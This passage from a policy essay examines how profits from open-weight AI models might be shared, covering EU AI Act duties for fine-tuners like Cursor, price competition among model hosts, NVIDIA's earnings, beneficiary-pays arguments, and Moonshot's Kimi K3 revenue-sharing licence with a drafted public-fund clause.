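Cursor's best defence would be that Composer 2 isn't a general-purpose model. The guidelines exclude models that can perform only a narrow set of tasks competently, even if training them took a great deal of compute. Sanger told Bloomberg that Composer 2 "won't be able to write poems" or help with taxes. But Cursor built it from a general-purpose model, and it can answer questions, write plans and search the web as well as edit code. The Commission would have to decide from the facts whether the exclusion applies.

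If Composer 2 does count as general-purpose, Cursor would probably have heavier duties than Moonshot. Epoch AI estimated that training Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Four times that is 2.4 × 10²⁵, above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The guidelines include the base model's compute in this total. Cursor would then have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model for serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It could contest the presumption. Kimi K2.5 itself would fall below the threshold unless Epoch AI's estimate is much too low.

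### Present status and limits of the test

These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, before Composer 2 launched. A year later, the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes a July 2026 law that postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but the enforcement date for general-purpose models did not change.

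Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. The AI Office expects to rely mainly on discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The one-third threshold is the Commission's interpretation, not binding law, and the EU's Court of Justice could reject it.

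Even a clear finding that Cursor is a provider wouldn't require it to share any of its earnings. A provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For a modifier, these duties cover only the modification. The maximum fine on revenue of $2 billion would be $60 million, but a company that met its duties would owe nothing, however much it earned. The rule could still help a tax authority or a charity identify the company behind a modified model. In Cursor's case, outsiders learned this only because Cursor had failed to hide a model name.

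The threshold also doesn't depend on earnings. Cursor's training used roughly 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, if Epoch AI's estimate and Robinson's fraction are both right. If Cursor had used the same amount of compute on a base model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, it would have added only 30% and stayed below the threshold, but it could have had the same customers and revenue. A tax on "AI developers" would face a similar difficulty in deciding who counts as one.

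Most fine-tuners use far less compute than the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. If 3,000 firms each modified Kimi K2.5 with a thousandth of its original compute, together they would use as much compute as Cursor did. None would become a provider, even if their combined profits were far larger than Cursor's.

Responsibility for these smaller modifications is not entirely clear. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original developer usually remains responsible, though this may change if the modifier sells the model under its own name. The Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the original developer what it changed. Orrick suggests that developers require such reports by contract, though this is hard when downloads are anonymous. The guidelines also don't specify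 whether several small modifications by the same firm are counted together. A firm that used a fifth of the original compute one year and another fifth the next would pass the threshold only if they are.

Developers also have a reason not to require payment for using open weights. The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. Under the guidelines, a developer can require attribution and keep the exemption, but loses it by charging for commercial use or for use above a certain scale. It is less clear how the guidelines apply to Kimi K2.5's licence, which requires attribution only from large products.

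A company can also profit from open weights without modifying them. The shipping firm that runs a published model unchanged adds no training compute, so the one-third test would never apply to it.

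## The open-weight hosting market: gains that reach users and chip makers

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, many hosts can sell the model. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that sixteen hosts were selling DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model. Customers could get the same model from another host, so no host could charge much more than the model cost to run. In such a market, the developer may earn nothing from the sales and the hosts very little, while customers receive most of the gain as consumer surplus. A pledge to share profits would then raise almost nothing, even if every company involved had signed it.

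### How competition removes the profit

Suppose demand for a model follows P = 10 − Q, where P is the price per unit of use and Q is the number of units sold. The first unit is worth almost 10 to its buyer, and each further unit is worth a little less. Running the model costs 2 per unit.

If one company keeps the weights closed, it can choose the price. To sell more, it has to lower the price for everyone, so Q units bring in (10 − Q) × Q and each extra unit adds 10 − 2Q to its revenue. It expands until this falls to the running cost of 2, at four units and a price of 6. The company makes 4 on each unit, or 16 in total. Its customers valued those units at between 6 and 10 and paid 6, so they gain 2 per unit on average, or 8 in total.

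If the company publishes the weights, a host that charges 6 will lose its customers to one that charges 5, and so on until the price falls to 2, which just covers the hosts' costs. Buyers then take eight units and gain an average of 4 on each, or 32 in total.

| | One closed seller | Competing hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 6 | 2 |
| Units sold | 4 | 8 |
| Sellers' profit | 16 | 0 |
| Buyers' surplus | 8 | 32 |
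| Total gain | 24 | 32 |
| Raised by a pledge of 20% of profit | 3.2 | 0 |

Buyers gain an additional 24, of which 16 used to be the seller's profit and 8 comes from sales that the higher price had prevented. Lower brackets or a flat rate would not help, because even a 100% pledge would collect nothing.

Economists count the return that owners need to stay in business as a cost. Real hosts would therefore report some profit in their accounts, and a pledge would take a share of it. But if the pledge left owners with less than they could earn elsewhere, they would raise prices or close, and customers would bear much of the cost.

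Hosts also differ more than the example assumes. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured six open models on competing hosts and found that the same model's speed, quality and availability varied sharply between hosts. One host's version did almost normally on knowledge questions but very badly on multi-step reasoning. More expensive hosts were consistently faster, so a fast host can probably keep some profit. Automatic comparison makes it harder to overcharge for anything else. *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that uses live measurements to pick among more than 80 hosts for each request. A developer can also limit competition through its licence, as Moonshot does by requiring some hosts of Kimi K3 to pay.

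The example leaves out the cost of training, which the developer pays before anyone sells the model. If training cost 10, the closed seller would still make a profit of 6, while a developer that gave its weights away would lose 10. RedMonk calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model" and reports that China helps subsidize Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, partly through an $8 billion investment fund. So investors and taxpayers are paying for some of the users' surplus, and future users would lose out if that funding stopped.

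### Prices and use since 2025

Nagle and Yue studied this market using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to dozens of hosts and developers. They recorded prices and token counts every day from May to September 2025. The average price, weighted by use, was $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed models. Open models handled about 21% of the tokens but brought in about 4% of the revenue.

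Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, as the example predicts, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between the number of hosts and the logarithm of the price was −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for only about 5% of the variation in log price. Some of this relationship may arise because small models are cheap to run and therefore attract more hosts. Having more sellers did not make closed models cheaper. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

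The gap between $0.23 and $1.86 may not all be profit, because closed models may need more computing per token. Most buyers also didn't take advantage of the lower price. Nagle and Yue calculated that all buyers together could have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to cheaper open ones that scored higher on benchmarks. Open models actually saved their users far less. Using the cheapest closed model of equal quality instead would have cost them an extra $350 million to $1.23 billion.

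Both estimates extrapolate from a marketplace that handles about 1% of the market or less, and they leave out people who run models on their own hardware. Buyers may also have had good reasons to stay with closed models. For example, they can sue an established company if things go wrong, and adapting software built around one model to work with another can be expensive.

Many customers of these marketplaces have since moved to open models. SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026) gives the open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens as 71.7%, up from 26.8% a year earlier. The investor Tunguz estimates the share at 69.1% in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. The share was 56% in August on a similar marketplace run by the software company Vercel, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

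Spending has shifted to open models less than token use has. SnipVote reports that open models cost a quarter as much as closed ones on average. If that ratio held for the tokens people bought, closed models would still have received about 61% of the spending with 28.3% of the tokens.

EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) compares the week of January 5 with the week of November 16. Spending rose 7.6-fold and the average price per token fell by 83%. A customer who followed these averages would have gone from spending $100 a week to $760, for 44 times as many tokens. Those tokens would have cost $4,400 at January's prices, but the $3,640 difference overstates the customer's gain, since few people would have bought so many at the old price. If quality stayed the same, the customer gained at least $83 a week, the saving on the tokens they were already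 buying. But part of the fall in price may reflect a move to cheaper, weaker models.

More recently, sellers have handled more work for no more money. In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose 39% while spending stayed flat.

It is less clear that open models force closed developers to lower their prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) links each major open release to price cuts by closed rivals and finds that the market has become less concentrated. The standard index of concentration, which is the sum of the squares of sellers' percentage market shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086. A monopoly would score 10,000, and five equal sellers would score 2,000.

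Two sets of listed prices suggest that closed developers face less price pressure than open-weight hosts. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) counted 732 price changes between August 22 and November 19, and 97% were for open-weight models. Only 6% of closed models changed price. Closed developers may cut prices by launching a cheaper model instead of repricing an old one, which this count would miss. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026) found that the median price of closed models was 5.6 times that of open ones, with no measurable change in the gap since 2023. Closed developers have kept a large premium, so a pledge from them could raise money if enough of that premium is profit.

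Innovators have usually kept very little of the value they create. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, modelled a firm that finds a cheaper way to produce something, keeps part of the saving as extra profit, and gradually loses that profit as rivals catch up. He fitted the model to data on American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001. Innovators kept about 7% of the gain at first, and he judged that this share shrank by about 20% a year. Over the life of an innovation, they captured about 2.2% of its value to society.

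If AI followed that pattern, developers would keep $2.2 billion from innovations worth $100 billion, and a pledge of 20% of that would raise $440 million. But Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century and the whole economy, including improvements that anyone could copy. A few AI companies that keep their weights secret and have scarce computing power might keep a much larger share.

### Profits in chips and cloud computing

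Competition among hosts brings the price down to what they pay to run the model, but some of that payment may be another company's profit. Suppose half of the running cost of 2 in the example is a chip maker's markup. Buyers still gain 32 and the hosts still earn nothing, but the chip maker earns 8. If it pledged 20% of its profit, it would owe 1.6.

If the chip maker had no rivals, publishing the weights would move the monopoly from the model to the chip. The chip maker would earn the most by raising the hosts' cost to 5.5 per unit. Hosts would pass this on to buyers and sell 4.5 units. The chip maker would earn 20.25, and buyers would keep only about 10.1.

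NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, earns enormous profits despite having rivals. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, it had revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so each $100 of sales cost it about $25 to supply. After research and other operating expenses, its operating income was $77.5 billion, up from $36 billion a year earlier.

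At that rate, NVIDIA would earn $310 billion in a year. If world product were $100 trillion, those earnings would be 0.31% of it, about three times the Windfall Clause's lowest threshold. If NVIDIA had signed the clause, it would owe 1% of the $210 billion above the threshold, or about $2.1 billion. A flat pledge of 20% of all earnings would raise $62 billion.

Much of this profit is unrelated to open weights, because NVIDIA's chips also train and run closed models. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue came from the largest cloud and internet companies and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses, but these figures don't show which models the chips run. Some of the profit is also a reward for years of risky research rather than rent. But NVIDIA clearly gains when more people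 run models, whoever made them. It has also agreed to buy the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Cloud companies may keep part of the gain too, especially when computing power is scarce. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) says Amazon and Microsoft probably host open models on a large scale, but he hasn't seen either company break down its usage by type of model. He calls the available measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

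### Is cheap access already a way of sharing?

Asking anyone for a donation may seem pointless if buyers already receive the whole gain. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) treats open-source release as one way of sharing AI's benefits. Companies and governments could also share the means of developing AI, such as computing power and data, or part of the money it earns. The paper acknowledges that such efforts may be redundant if the market spreads the benefits quickly by itself.

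The worked example supports this view. If the closed seller gave away its entire profit of 16, its customers and the recipients would together have 24, whereas publishing the weights gives buyers 32. Open release also avoids having to enforce a promise years later, because a developer can't take back a file that thousands of people have copied.

Open models can also serve people whom companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model runs on the phone. A New Zealand broadcaster is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. A country that runs and alters its own copy of a model also depends less on foreign companies, a benefit that a cash payment might not provide.

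But consumer surplus goes only to people who can buy. At a price of 2, the example's last two units go unsold because the people who want them would pay less. Some of these people may have little use for the model, but others may need it badly and have only 1 to spend. Dennis and colleagues point out that AI requires computing hardware and reliable internet access, which many people in poorer countries lack. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty. A free model doesn't help someone without a phone, but a share of AI profits could buy them a phone or food. The poorest users may also have to use weaker models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* warns that the most capable models, at $10 to $30 per million tokens, could remain too expensive for all but the wealthiest.

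Workers who lose their jobs can lose far more than they save through cheap access. A translator whose clients switch to an open model might lose $40,000 a year and save $100 by using the model herself. Her former clients may gain more than she loses, so they could compensate her and still benefit, but nothing in the market makes them do it. Cheap access can also make the problem worse. If each unit in the earlier example replaced an hour of paid work, publishing the weights would raise the hours lost from four to eight, while the money from the pledge would fall from 3.2 to zero.

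Many of the buyers are themselves companies. A shipping firm that saves $10 million by planning its routes with an open model might lower its prices, but if it has few competitors, it can keep most of the saving for its shareholders. The consumer surplus then becomes profit again, but for a firm that never promised to share it. Where chip makers and cloud companies can charge well above their costs, part of the gain never reaches buyers.

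Open release shares the gains from AI, sometimes very generously, with people who can use the models. But it doesn't compensate people whom AI leaves worse off or provide for those who cannot use AI. Doing either takes money, which a developer in a competitive market may not have.

### Whether those who benefit should pay

Most users, hosts and chip makers have made no promise, so any duty they have must rest on something else. The beneficiary-pays principle holds that people can owe something because they benefited, even if they did nothing wrong themselves. Butt (2007) defends a version of it in *On Benefiting from Injustice*. He argues that someone who truly objects to an injustice should want to undo its effects, and can't consistently make an exception for the effects they profit from. The beneficiary therefore owes the victims compensation, but only up to the amount of the benefit.

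Page (2012) applied the principle to countries in *Give It Up for Climate Change*, arguing that those that have benefited most from activities that cause climate change should bear the largest share of the costs. The principle is useful there because many of the original polluters are dead or didn't know they were doing harm, while the wealth they created still exists.

Butt's version requires an injustice, and publishing weights for anyone to use is not obviously unjust. The clearest candidate is the use of books, articles and pictures to train models without their creators' permission. If that was wrong, a host that sells the model and a clinic that uses it both benefit from the wrong and would owe the creators something, although neither copied anything. A translator whose published work helped to train the model would have a claim, but one who only lost clients to it would not, unless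 that loss was itself an injustice. People who are poor for reasons unrelated to AI would have no claim either. The principle can therefore create obligations for people who never signed a pledge, but most pledges are meant to help a much wider group than the victims of the injustice.

Philosophers also disagree about the principle itself. Huseby (2015), in *Should the Beneficiaries Pay?*, rejects it both for climate change and in general. Knight (2013), in *Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck*, argues that the examples used to defend it equally support a duty on anyone who is well off through luck. Suppose a shipping firm and a landowner each become $10 million richer by chance, but only the firm's gain comes from using a model trained on copied books. If Knight is right, it would seem odd to ask only the firm to help people in need. The duty would then depend less on having benefited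 from AI and more on ability to pay.

One could drop the requirement of injustice and say that anyone who gains from a shared achievement owes something in return. AI depends on centuries of writing and research, much of it paid for by the public. Nozick (1974) argued against this kind of reasoning in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, using the example of neighbours who set up a public-address system and take turns entertaining the street. He thought a resident who has enjoyed listening does not owe them a day of work. Unlike the resident, a firm that downloads a model has chosen to take the benefit, but the developer offered it for free. A patient whose hospital uses the model may not have chosen the benefit at all. The principle also covers far too much, since almost all modern wealth depends on other people's knowledge.

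Even if some version of the principle is right, its demands on each party would differ greatly. If half of the running cost in the example is the chip maker's markup, the gains are as follows:

| Party | Gain | A fifth of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 32 | 6.4 |
| Hosts | 0 | 0 |
| Chip maker | 8 | 1.6 |

The one-fifth rate comes from the pledge in the example. Under Butt's principle, a beneficiary could owe the entire gain if all of it came from an injustice.

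Hosts would owe little because competition keeps their profits low. A host that earned a high profit by being faster than its rivals would owe more, but it could argue that the profit came from its own engineering.

Buyers might together owe the most, but their gains are hard to measure. Suppose two customers each pay 2 for a unit. One would have paid 9 and so gains 7, while the other would have paid 3 and gains 1. The host bills them the same amount, so it can't tell who gained more, and a tax on use would charge them equally. The gain also depends on the alternative. Buyers gain 32 compared with having no model, but only 24 compared with buying from the closed seller. If another open model were almost as good, they might gain very little from this one.

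The chip maker's gain is much easier to find. A fifth of NVIDIA's operating income for one quarter is $15.5 billion, while a fifth of the highest estimate of what open models saved their users in all of 2025 is $246 million. These figures cover different years, and the second includes only savings over the next-best closed model. Users' full surplus from AI may be far larger. Nagle and Yue cite an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that chatbots, most of them closed, produce $97 billion in consumer surplus.

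But NVIDIA could argue that its profits come from designing better chips, not from anything its customers copied. Under Butt's version, someone would have to estimate how much less NVIDIA would have earned if developers had trained only on material they had permission to use. For a clinic that saves a few hundred dollars a year, the same calculation would probably cost more than the clinic could owe.

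## The Kimi K3 License: a duty to pay attached to the weights

Hosts in a competitive market have little profit to share, but they have revenue. On July 27, 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 under a licence that lets it claim part of that revenue. Most companies can use the model for free, but most that sell access to it must first make a deal with Moonshot. The money goes to Moonshot, but a developer could use the same method to pay into a fund for the public.

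### What the licence requires

Moonshot AI's licence gives anyone free permission to use, copy, alter, distribute and sell the model, subject to a few conditions. Anyone who passes on a copy must include the copyright and permission notices.

The main condition applies to "Model as a Service" businesses, which let outsiders use a language model and control its inputs, settings or training data. If such a business and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over any twelve consecutive months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before making commercial use of K3 or anything derived from it. The licence does not set a price for that agreement.

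The $20 million threshold includes revenue unrelated to K3, so a new hosting service owned by a large retailer would need an agreement on its first day. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models already exceeds it.

Several uses escape this condition:

- A company may build K3 into specific features of a product for end users, provided it doesn't also run a hosting business above the threshold.
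- A service may pass customers' requests to a model that another company hosts.
- A company of any size may use K3 internally, as long as outsiders don't receive the model, its outputs or its capabilities.
- Anyone may use K3 through Moonshot's own products or a certified partner.

The licence also keeps Kimi K2.5's display condition, with the same thresholds, so very large products must show the name "Kimi K3". The exemptions for internal use and certified partners apply to this duty too.

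A shipping firm that plans its routes with K3 therefore owes nothing, however much it saves. A company like Cursor would probably only have to display a name, since a code editor is a product for end users. The licence charges the businesses whose sales are easiest to see, even though competition leaves them with little of the gain.

### What hosts did and charged

On the day of the release, Willison found seven hosts selling K3 through OpenRouter. Most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Three days later, TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that customers of Microsoft's cloud could use the model through Fireworks.

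The number of hosts soon passed ten, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. Several ran the model on their own computers, and a few, such as DigitalOcean, charged slightly less than Moonshot. Wallstreetcn found no evidence that Moonshot had set the hosts' prices, but it considers such similar prices odd for an open-weight model because the hosts have different costs.

Moonshot also wanted the largest cloud companies to sell K3. In August, Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reported that Moonshot was asking all three for up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services. It had already signed similar agreements with some smaller platforms. On September 21, Amazon began selling K3, and *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026) reported that revenue sharing with foreign cloud companies had taken effect, with payments based on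 customers' usage. The report doesn't give the percentage. In November, Microsoft began selling the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at $2.30 and $11.50 per million tokens, 23% below K3's price at release (Microsoft, 2026).

Large companies agreed to pay for a model that anyone could download, but working out what they owe is harder. The early talks had not settled how Moonshot would audit token use or what customer data it could see. Large customers also buy many cloud services in one discounted contract. If a bank pays $40 million for a package that includes K3, the cloud company could attribute $2 million or $8 million of that to the model.

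A charge on revenue can raise money even when a pledge of profit would raise nothing. In the earlier example of competing hosts, demand followed P = 10 − Q, and running the model cost 2 per unit. If hosts must hand over 30% of revenue, they must charge 2 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.86, per unit to cover that cost.

| Share of revenue owed | Price | Units sold | Buyers' surplus | Amount collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
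| 0% | 2.00 | 8.0 | 32.0 | 0 |
| 5% | 2.11 | 7.9 | 31.2 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 2.86 | 7.1 | 25.5 | 6.1 |

The hosts make no profit in any of these cases. They collect the money from buyers through higher prices. At 30%, buyers lose 6.5 and Moonshot receives 6.1. The other 0.4 is lost because some people no longer buy.

### A clause that would pay a public fund

A developer could keep most of Moonshot's licence and replace the separate agreement with a fixed duty to share. In plain words, it might read:

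1. **Who pays:** You must pay if you sell access to this model, or a product that runs on it, and you and your affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over twelve months.
2. **How much:** You owe 5% of what you receive from those sales, starting with the first dollar.
3. **To whom:** You pay an independent fund named in this licence, which must spend the money for the benefit of the public. The developer cannot waive the payment.
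4. **Records:** You report your sales every year and let the fund's auditor check them.
5. **Later versions:** If you pass on this model, or one made by altering it, merging it with others or training on its outputs, you must attach these terms.

The first two terms avoid the Windfall Clause's problem with divided profits. Suppose forty hosts each sell $25 million of access to the model in a year, for a total of $1 billion. Together they would owe the fund $50 million, the same as a single host that made all the sales. If the clause instead exempted each host's first $20 million of sales, the forty hosts would owe only $10 million, and fifty hosts with $20 million each would owe nothing.

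The draft also covers product makers, which Moonshot's licence leaves out. Alibaba has started to move in this direction. Its new licence for the Qwen models requires large businesses that sell AI coding and office tools to get separate authorization, according to Wallstreetcn. A product maker should be able to deduct what it pays a host that has already paid the fund, so that the same money isn't counted twice.

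Internal use is harder to include because there is no sale to measure. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, proposed a broader charge in his Post-Open project, which was still at the draft stage in 2024. Large companies would pay a share of their revenue to use a whole collection of software, and the money would go to its developers. A similar charge for AI would apply to the shipping firm, but it could be out of proportion to the benefit. If the firm had $1 billion in revenue and saved $10 million by using the model, a charge of 1% of revenue would take the entire saving.

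A developer can adopt this clause without its rivals, and hosts accept the duty when they decide to sell the model. However, a host that owes 5% to the fund will pay the developer less. Moonshot could provide the same public benefit by donating a sixth of a 30% revenue share, but those payments would stop if it went bankrupt or changed its mind.

### Whether copyright protects weights

A licence permits something the law would otherwise forbid. Copyright law forbids unauthorized copying of ordinary software, so a company that breaks a software licence's conditions risks an infringement claim. But it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights.

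American copyright protects original expression by human authors, but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. The cost of training doesn't change this. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the effort of compiling a telephone directory did not make its listings copyrightable. A developer could argue that its engineers' choices of data, design and training method shaped the weights. But no engineer chose any particular weight, so it is hard to identify the engineers' expression in the file. European law protects some databases that took a large investment to make, though weights may not qualify as a database.

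Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, argue that lawmakers should consider each component of an AI system separately, such as its data, source code and weights. Copyright is one reason to do so. Moonshot's licence covers code, documentation and weights, and copyright clearly protects code. But a host can run K3 with other people's programs, such as vLLM, so it may need only the weights from Moonshot.

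If copyright doesn't apply, the duty to pay has to rest on a contract. A developer could make everyone accept the terms before downloading, but that wouldn't bind people who got a copy from someone else. The developer could sue the person who shared the copy, but that person might have very little money, and a rich host could use the copy without owing the fund anything.

Hosts have reasons to sign even if the copyright claim is weak. Modal, another host, worked with Moonshot to have K3 ready on the day of its release, and Together AI's partnership with Moonshot also covers future models. A developer could refuse this kind of help to hosts that don't pay the fund. Refusing would be more effective against hosts that want each new model immediately than against those content to run an old one.

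### Who could sue

A member of the public probably couldn't sue a host for failing to pay. Copyright law generally lets only the copyright owner or someone with an exclusive licence sue. A fund named in a contract might be able to sue as an intended beneficiary, but only against someone who had accepted it.

Relying on the developer to sue would be risky, because the host might be its largest customer. The developer could also publish the same weights again on free terms, and anyone who took the new copy would owe nothing. The duty would be more secure if the developer transferred any copyright to the fund before release and the fund licensed the model back. The fund could then sue in its own name, and the developer would have no right to publish the weights on other terms.

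The clause should also specify which country's law applies and which courts hear disputes. Moonshot's licence doesn't, so a dispute between a Chinese developer and an American host might begin with an argument about which country's courts should hear it.

Governments could prevent payment too. Interconnected notes that an American host could previously sell a Chinese open-weight model without any agreement with its developer. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, suggests that downloading such a model might count as a transfer of information, which the US government has less power to restrict. A contract to share revenue is much more clearly a business transaction. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, which could make it illegal for American hosts to pay the company. Payments to an independent fund in another country might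 be safer, but the government could still object to the licence that requires them.

### Fine-tuned, merged and distilled models

The duty to pay also needs to bind people who get the model from a fine-tuner instead of the original developer. Moonshot's condition covers "derivative works", but the licence lets recipients sublicense the model and doesn't state whether a sublicence must repeat the payment condition. The French company Mistral was more explicit in its licence for Devstral 2, which Willison quotes in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*. Mistral's licence bars companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue from using the model, including altered and combined versions, "whether provided by Mistral AI or by a third party".

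If weights have copyright protection, a lightly fine-tuned copy is the easiest case. Almost all of its weights may still be close to the originals, so the fund could compare the two files. If a host keeps its version private, the fund would first need evidence that the host had used the model, such as the model name that exposed Cursor.

Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. This usually requires models of the same design, so most merges combine fine-tuned versions of a common base. If that base had the sharing clause in its license, every version would owe money to the same fund, and the merged model could simply owe 5%.

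When a merged model inherits duties to pay from several developers, the payments add up. With ten duties of 5% each, a host would owe half its revenue, and nobody would sell the model. The licences could cap the total at 5% and split it equally among the funds, but every developer would have to adopt compatible terms before release. Merging models could also make the original weights hard to recognize, especially after further training.

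Distillation breaks the link more completely. A developer asks one model many questions and trains another to imitate its answers. The new model doesn't have to contain any of the old one's weights, so the fund probably couldn't claim it was a copy. Copyright in the answers wouldn't help much either, since a model wrote them.

A contract can prohibit distillation. Databricks' terms, for example, bar its customers from using Kimi models' outputs to train a model that competes with Kimi. But Moonshot's own licence for K3 has no such restriction, and a person who runs the weights on their own computers has no contract with Databricks.

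The fifth term of the draft clause could therefore bind someone who had agreed to it, but probably not a stranger who trained on answers posted online. It would also be hard to prove what someone had trained on. US officials have accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable to help create K3. Moonshot replied that K3's performance came from original changes to its architecture, and the dispute was unresolved when Reuters reported on it in August. A charitable fund would struggle to bill for distillation if governments and leading developers can't agree on whether it took place.

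### Competition from free models

Even an enforceable clause would raise no money if everyone used another model. DeepSeek publishes V4 under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use without payment. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* lists the same licence for the official Pro release that replaced the preview. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash also uses that licence, according to TMTPost's *免费的代价*, and Tencent's Hy4 preview has similarly free terms.

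Free licence terms suit Z.ai's business. TMTPost reports that 86.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from its own platform and paid access to its models. Free copies introduce developers to those models, and some later become paying customers. Moonshot needs other companies' computers more than Z.ai does. When K3 appeared, Moonshot had so little computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers, and under its earlier licences other hosts could serve the excess demand and keep all the revenue.

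Other developers have added conditions for large businesses, though not always to make money. MiniMax requires written permission to use its M3 model in products with more than $20 million in annual revenue. Z.ai requires companies above a $10 billion threshold to pass a safety review before hosting its larger GLM-5.3. A host that wants to avoid conditions still has good models to choose from, but fewer than if every Chinese developer had kept the MIT licence.

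Meta's Llama models show how a licence condition can put a developer at a disadvantage. The Llama licence requires a company to ask Meta for permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. Only a few companies are that large, and the rest pay no licence fee. Even so, Willison wrote in April 2025 that the terms were becoming a liability for Meta because Llama now had strong open-weight rivals. Meta later switched to a closed model, which is another way for a developer to keep control of its revenue.

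A small duty might not drive many buyers away. At K3's initial prices, a job with ten million input tokens and one million output tokens costs $45. If a host had to pay a 5% share and passed all of it on to the customer, the job would cost about $47.40. A customer who gets better results from K3 would probably pay the extra $2.40. A customer who considers DeepSeek V4 Pro equally good has no reason to pay it, and would have even more reason to avoid a 30% share.

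A developer's lead may also be short. Wallstreetcn describes 30% as the most a developer can ask for while its model is ahead. In October, less than three months after K3's weights appeared, Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected the new K3.1 Pro to pass models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek and become the best open-weight model. Moonshot could charge for each new model, but it would have to keep producing models better than the free ones.

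### Only new releases can carry the duty

The developer has to include the payment clause when it first publishes the weights. AboutCode's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* reproduces the licence for Kimi K2, which gave anyone free permission to use, alter, distribute and sell the model. Moonshot can offer new terms to people who download K2 today, but those who already have copies can keep using and sharing them on the old terms. The same applies to Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

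This may matter less if AI keeps improving quickly. Most customers might abandon a free model from 2026 for a much better one from 2028, and a developer could attach the sharing clause to the newer model. But many jobs don't need the newest model. A hospital satisfied with a 2026 model for summarizing records could run it for decades, and a fine-tuner could keep improving the free version for other hospitals.

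In the earlier scenario, many of the people growing rich from AI in 2035 run altered copies of an old published model. If its developer had released it with a sharing clause, the fund would at least have a claim against hosts it could identify, but under the MIT licence the developer could not make those hosts pay in 2035.

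## Covenant-72B: a model trained by an open network of contributors

A payment clause needs a developer to attach it before the weights are released, and decentralized training could remove that developer. The largest test so far is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter language model that dozens of contributors trained together over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, March 2026). Anyone with the right hardware could join without asking permission, and anyone may now use the weights for free under the Apache licence.

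There was a company behind the run, though, Covenant AI. The training took place on Bittensor, a network that pays people in its own crypto token, TAO, for supplying computing and other AI work. Bittensor records these payments on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together.

### How strangers trained one model

Each contributor ran a full copy of the model on at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. The contributors then repeated the same round thousands of times:

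1. Each contributor trained its copy for about 20 minutes on its assigned part of the data.
2. It worked out how far each weight had moved, kept only the largest changes and uploaded them to online storage.
3. A validator, a computer that checks other participants' work, scored the uploads and chose up to 20 of them.
4. Every contributor downloaded the chosen updates and applied their average, so that all the copies matched again.

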